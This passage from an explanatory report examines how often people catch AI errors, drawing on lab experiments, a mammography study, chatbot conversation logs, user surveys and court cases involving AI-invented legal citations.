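| Shaw and Nave | 20 cents and a lottery ticket | Yes | Yes, with simple reasoning | Overruled 42.3% instead of 20.0% |

The size of the reward can't explain the pattern on its own, because the largest reward brought no improvement and a much smaller one came with the largest improvement. A better fit is whether people could find the error. Puzzles and mazes contain everything needed to expose a wrong answer, while hotel reviews do not. The film questions fall in between, because a minority of participants remembered the detail. But only the puzzle solvers received feedback throughout, so these four experiments can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of errors being easy to find. Shaw and Nave could have separated the two by adding a group with pay alone and a group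 with feedback alone.

Even with money at stake and feedback after every puzzle, people who consulted a wrong assistant still followed it or failed to overrule it in more than half of cases. Much of the improvement also had little to do with the AI. On the puzzle they solved alone, people with pay and feedback were right 64.2% of the time, against 42.4% for the others. When the assistant was wrong, these figures fell to 45.5% and 30.7%, relative drops of 29% and 28%. The drops are rough estimates because each person solved only one puzzle alone. But they suggest that pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles, while the share of right answers they lost when the assistant was wrong stayed about the same.

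## Whether the laboratory findings hold in everyday work

Shaw and Nave's paid participants learned after every puzzle whether the AI had misled them. At work, people may hear of a mistake months later or never. They also see far fewer mistakes than participants in most experiments, where the AI's error rate was often 30% to 50%. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model write legal documents, then looked up more than 8,000 of the citations. About 25% of the citations from early models were invented or had the wrong case name. That rate fell to 1.23% for the best model of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model and the newest they tested.

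Other differences could make people either more or less careful than they are in a laboratory. A lawyer who cites a case the AI invented may lose clients, which is a stronger reason to check than the few cents a participant loses for missing an error. Someone who has used a tool for a year may know which of its answers to distrust, or may have stopped checking because it is usually right. Time pressure at work comes mostly from having a lot to do, so people can choose which checks to skip.

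### Why people miss rare errors

When errors are rare, people have less reason to check for them and more trouble recognising them when they do check. Suppose a reviewer notices an odd phrase that appears in 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If 40% of all outputs are wrong, an output with that phrase has an 84% chance of being wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 7%. A reviewer who knows that errors are rare will therefore want stronger evidence before objecting and will let through a larger share of the wrong outputs, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

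Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, looked for this effect in mammography. They took 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital. Half were from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, whereas in ordinary screening fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. Three radiologists read the images in pairs, without knowing how many showed cancer, and discussed any that either reader found suspicious. They did this first without AI, then with it at least six weeks later. The researchers compared the three radiologists' decisions with those of the radiologists who had originally screened the women.

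| Who read the mammograms | Women with cancer recalled for tests | Healthy women recalled for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, ordinary screening | 61% | 2% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 33% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 14% |

The study radiologists found more of the cancers than the original readers did, but they also recalled many more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in these images and became readier to recall. That is plausible, but the study didn't randomise how common cancer was. The original readers were also different people, whose decisions affected real patients and who knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies.

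These differences seem to have affected the results. Without AI, the study radiologists were worse than the original readers at telling cancer from healthy tissue, perhaps because they lacked the patients' histories. On these figures, d′, which measures this ability, was about 1.3 for the study radiologists and 2.4 for the original readers. A greater readiness to recall patients would not by itself have changed d′.

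The AI's threshold for flagging an image came from ordinary screening. Alone, it flagged 69% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women. The radiologists moved towards this threshold when they used the AI, and flagged fewer images. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed. After seeing the AI's result, one radiologist cleared 66 mammograms that had first looked suspicious, 25 of them wrongly, and the other cleared 102, 32 of them wrongly. Both seldom changed their minds when they had seen strong signs of cancer. The AI still helped on balance, since d′ rose to about 1.8 and the number of healthy women recalled fell by more than half.

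Nobody in the study used the AI in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so the study doesn't show how often radiologists would miss the AI's mistakes there. They might miss more, because a wrong "clear" result would match what they already expected.

If people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, laboratory experiments understate the error acceptance rate at work. But the experiments greatly overstate the number of errors that get through, because far fewer outputs are wrong in everyday work.

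Even if errors are rare in single outputs, a long document may well contain one. If mistakes are independent, a legal brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one bad citation at the lowest error rate Liu and colleagues found, and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate.

### What people do with a chatbot's answers

Most experiments ask people to judge an AI's answer, but in ordinary conversations nobody reminds them to. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers, each with the user's next message. The conversations came from two collections that users made public or agreed to share, and an AI model sorted the messages. In 368,644 cases, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users carried on without visible doubt in 71.3% of these cases. In the other 28.7%, they asked for a source or confirmation, or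 disputed the answer.

The share of errors that people catch may differ from 28.7%, because the researchers didn't know which answers were wrong. People who looked up an answer elsewhere and were satisfied count as accepting it, while asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" counts as checking, even though the chatbot may have repeated its mistake. The data also exclude answers that got no reply, including the last answer in many conversations, which may be the one the user copied into a document.

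Checking and disputing were concentrated in a minority of conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, more than 70% of those exchanges showed some visible doubt. About 14% of conversations about technical help were in this top tenth, compared with 5% of those about writing. The cost-benefit view can explain this difference, since a programmer can often test an answer by running the code. But programmers may also notice errors without deliberately checking for them, because faulty code can stop working, whereas a false sentence in an essay causes no such failure.

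The wording of the answer made less difference. After adjustment for topic, length and other factors, users were about 10% more likely to check an answer, relative to accepting it, if it expressed uncertainty, and 47% more likely if it included a disclaimer. These are associations, and a chatbot may add disclaimers to answers that users would have questioned anyway.

In addition, only 1.33% of answers contained a web address, although nearly 32% seemed to refer to research, experts or some other authority. Some links may have appeared on screen without being saved in the record. Even so, the benefit of links that Kim and colleagues found may apply to few of these conversations.

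### What people say about checking

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar tools. Among those who used them, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. One participant was more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would have a greater impact, when the answer seemed illogical, or when they knew too little to judge it. This reasoning is close to the cost-benefit view.

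But some participants who claimed to always verify everything also said they relied on AI summaries without questioning them. The survey included an example of an invented answer, which made some people trust AI less on the spot and may have made others exaggerate how careful they were. In a larger international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which Ryser and colleagues cite, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy.

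*If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (Viana, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 36 graduate students at an American university. Thirty-five described invented content as a risk, and 31 said they checked answers outside the AI model. The 31 include everyone who reported doing so, however rarely.

One student used ChatGPT to write code for statistical analysis and accepted a function that generated the results the student wanted to see. The student noticed the problem only because the graph stayed the same whatever data went in. After leaving basic steps in the programming language to the AI, the student had also forgotten how to do them, which made the AI's code harder to judge. Sutton and colleagues' theory of technology dominance predicts this kind of skill loss.

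For some students, checking took so long that AI was no longer worth using. One stopped asking it for research papers because identifying the fake ones took at least as long as finding real ones. Of the 36 students, 22 had given up AI for particular tasks because it caused too much trouble. This response doesn't show up in data on how people use AI output, because someone who stops using AI for a task has no output to check.

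The surveys and the chat records can't show how much people exaggerate their checking, because they cover different people. Also, the 38% is a share of people while the 28.7% is a share of replies, and the chat records leave out any checks made on other websites. Laboratory records suggest that the gap between reported and actual checking could be large, since most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link. Researchers could measure this gap better by asking people how often they check AI answers and then, with their permission, recording what they do over several weeks of ordinary work.

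### Invented citations in court

Court filings are one of the few places where unchecked AI errors leave a public record. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up. It held just over 410 cases when the news site 404 Media analysed it in 2025. According to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), there were 1,345 by April 2026, involving 509 lawyers, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gives a count of 2,203 in October, including 1,264 from 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reported in November that more than 800 of the cases involved licensed lawyers and most of the rest involved people without a lawyer.

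Small firms account for most of the cases in which lawyers filed AI errors. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Small firms have fewer people to check a draft, but they may also file a large share of all court documents, so these figures don't show that they file AI errors more often than larger firms. Sullivan & Cromwell, a large firm, also filed AI errors despite having a second reviewer.

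404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collects lawyers' explanations from court records. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief asked a paralegal to draft it and said he had no time to review it carefully. A South Carolina lawyer blamed haste and a naive understanding of the technology. A New York lawyer had not checked a clerk's citations and blamed the recent death of her husband. Liu and colleagues also cite several cases in which lawyers said they lacked time.

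The lawyers wrote these explanations to judges who could punish them, so they had good reason to choose sympathetic ones and to avoid saying that they hadn't thought it was worth checking, even if that was true.

The lawyers most often blamed an assistant. A lawyer who signs a paralegal's draft may not know that an AI wrote any of it, and in that case deference to machines can't explain why the lawyer didn't check it. In Arizona, a lawyer said the firm had relied on the professionalism and past work of an experienced brief writer. In most laboratory experiments, participants are told that the advice comes from an AI, so the results reveal little about errors in work presented as a trusted colleague's. The experiment with Greek teachers suggests that such errors can persist too, since teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still left nearly half of the error in place.

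### Why lawyers miss errors that a quick search would find

Looking up a case takes little legal skill. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, offers a free tool that shows whether a citation leads to a real case. If each search takes a minute and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking a brief with 20 citations costs $100. A California court fined one lawyer $10,000 for invented quotations. With a fine that size, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of being caught with an invented citation is above 1%.

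At the lowest error rate Liu and colleagues measured, 22% of AI-written briefs of this length would contain a bad citation. Even if courts caught only one in ten of those, the lawyer's chance of being caught would be 2.2%. The cost-benefit view can therefore explain the missing check only if the lawyer misjudged the odds or expected a much smaller penalty. A lawyer in Hawaii had to pay only $100, but also said that the publicity was bad for business.

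Some lawyers do seem to have misjudged how likely AI errors were. The California lawyer said he hadn't known that AI often makes up legal sources. He may have known plenty of law, but knowing this about the tool would have given him a reason to check. The knowledge view is usually about expertise in the subject, which is little help to someone who sees no reason to use it.

Other lawyers checked their citations, but did it badly. One in Louisiana said she had verified hers with a research product from the legal publisher Westlaw, without realising that the product used AI. In the step formula, she failed at the noticing step rather than the checking step. More time would have helped her only if she had used it to consult a different source.

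A search also can't catch every kind of error. In 933 of the 2,203 cases that Demir counts, someone cited a real authority for a point it didn't support. A reviewer has to read the decision to discover this, which takes longer than a search and requires some legal knowledge. Courts probably miss more of these errors than of the invented cases, so the database may understate how common they are.

Checking may also take more work even as AI error rates fall. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and drew on less familiar cases. If a model's error rate per citation falls from 2% to 1% but it cites 30 cases instead of 10, the expected number of errors rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the reviewer has three times as many cases to look up. When the person filing the document skips this work, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to do it.

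Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real briefs and built a system in which an AI looked for them by searching legal databases. With GPT-5, the system caught 84.4% of the errors, but judging by its published scores, about six in ten of its warnings were false. It was weakest at spotting wrong page numbers. In ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer than in this test, an even larger share of the warnings would be false, and reviewers might learn to ignore them.

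### Why caught filings don't give a rate

Researchers can't calculate an error rate from the number of caught filings without knowing how many filings people write with AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But an AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints, depending on its settings.

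The database also leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors that no court noticed. It therefore can't show whether lawyers are better than laypeople at catching AI's mistakes, although lawyers account for fewer of the cases. Suppose courts had caught 800 filings by lawyers and 1,200 by people representing themselves. If lawyers had filed 80,000 documents written with AI and the others 12,000, courts would have caught 1% of the lawyers' documents and 10% of the others'. With 8,000 and 120,000 documents instead, the percentages would be reversed.
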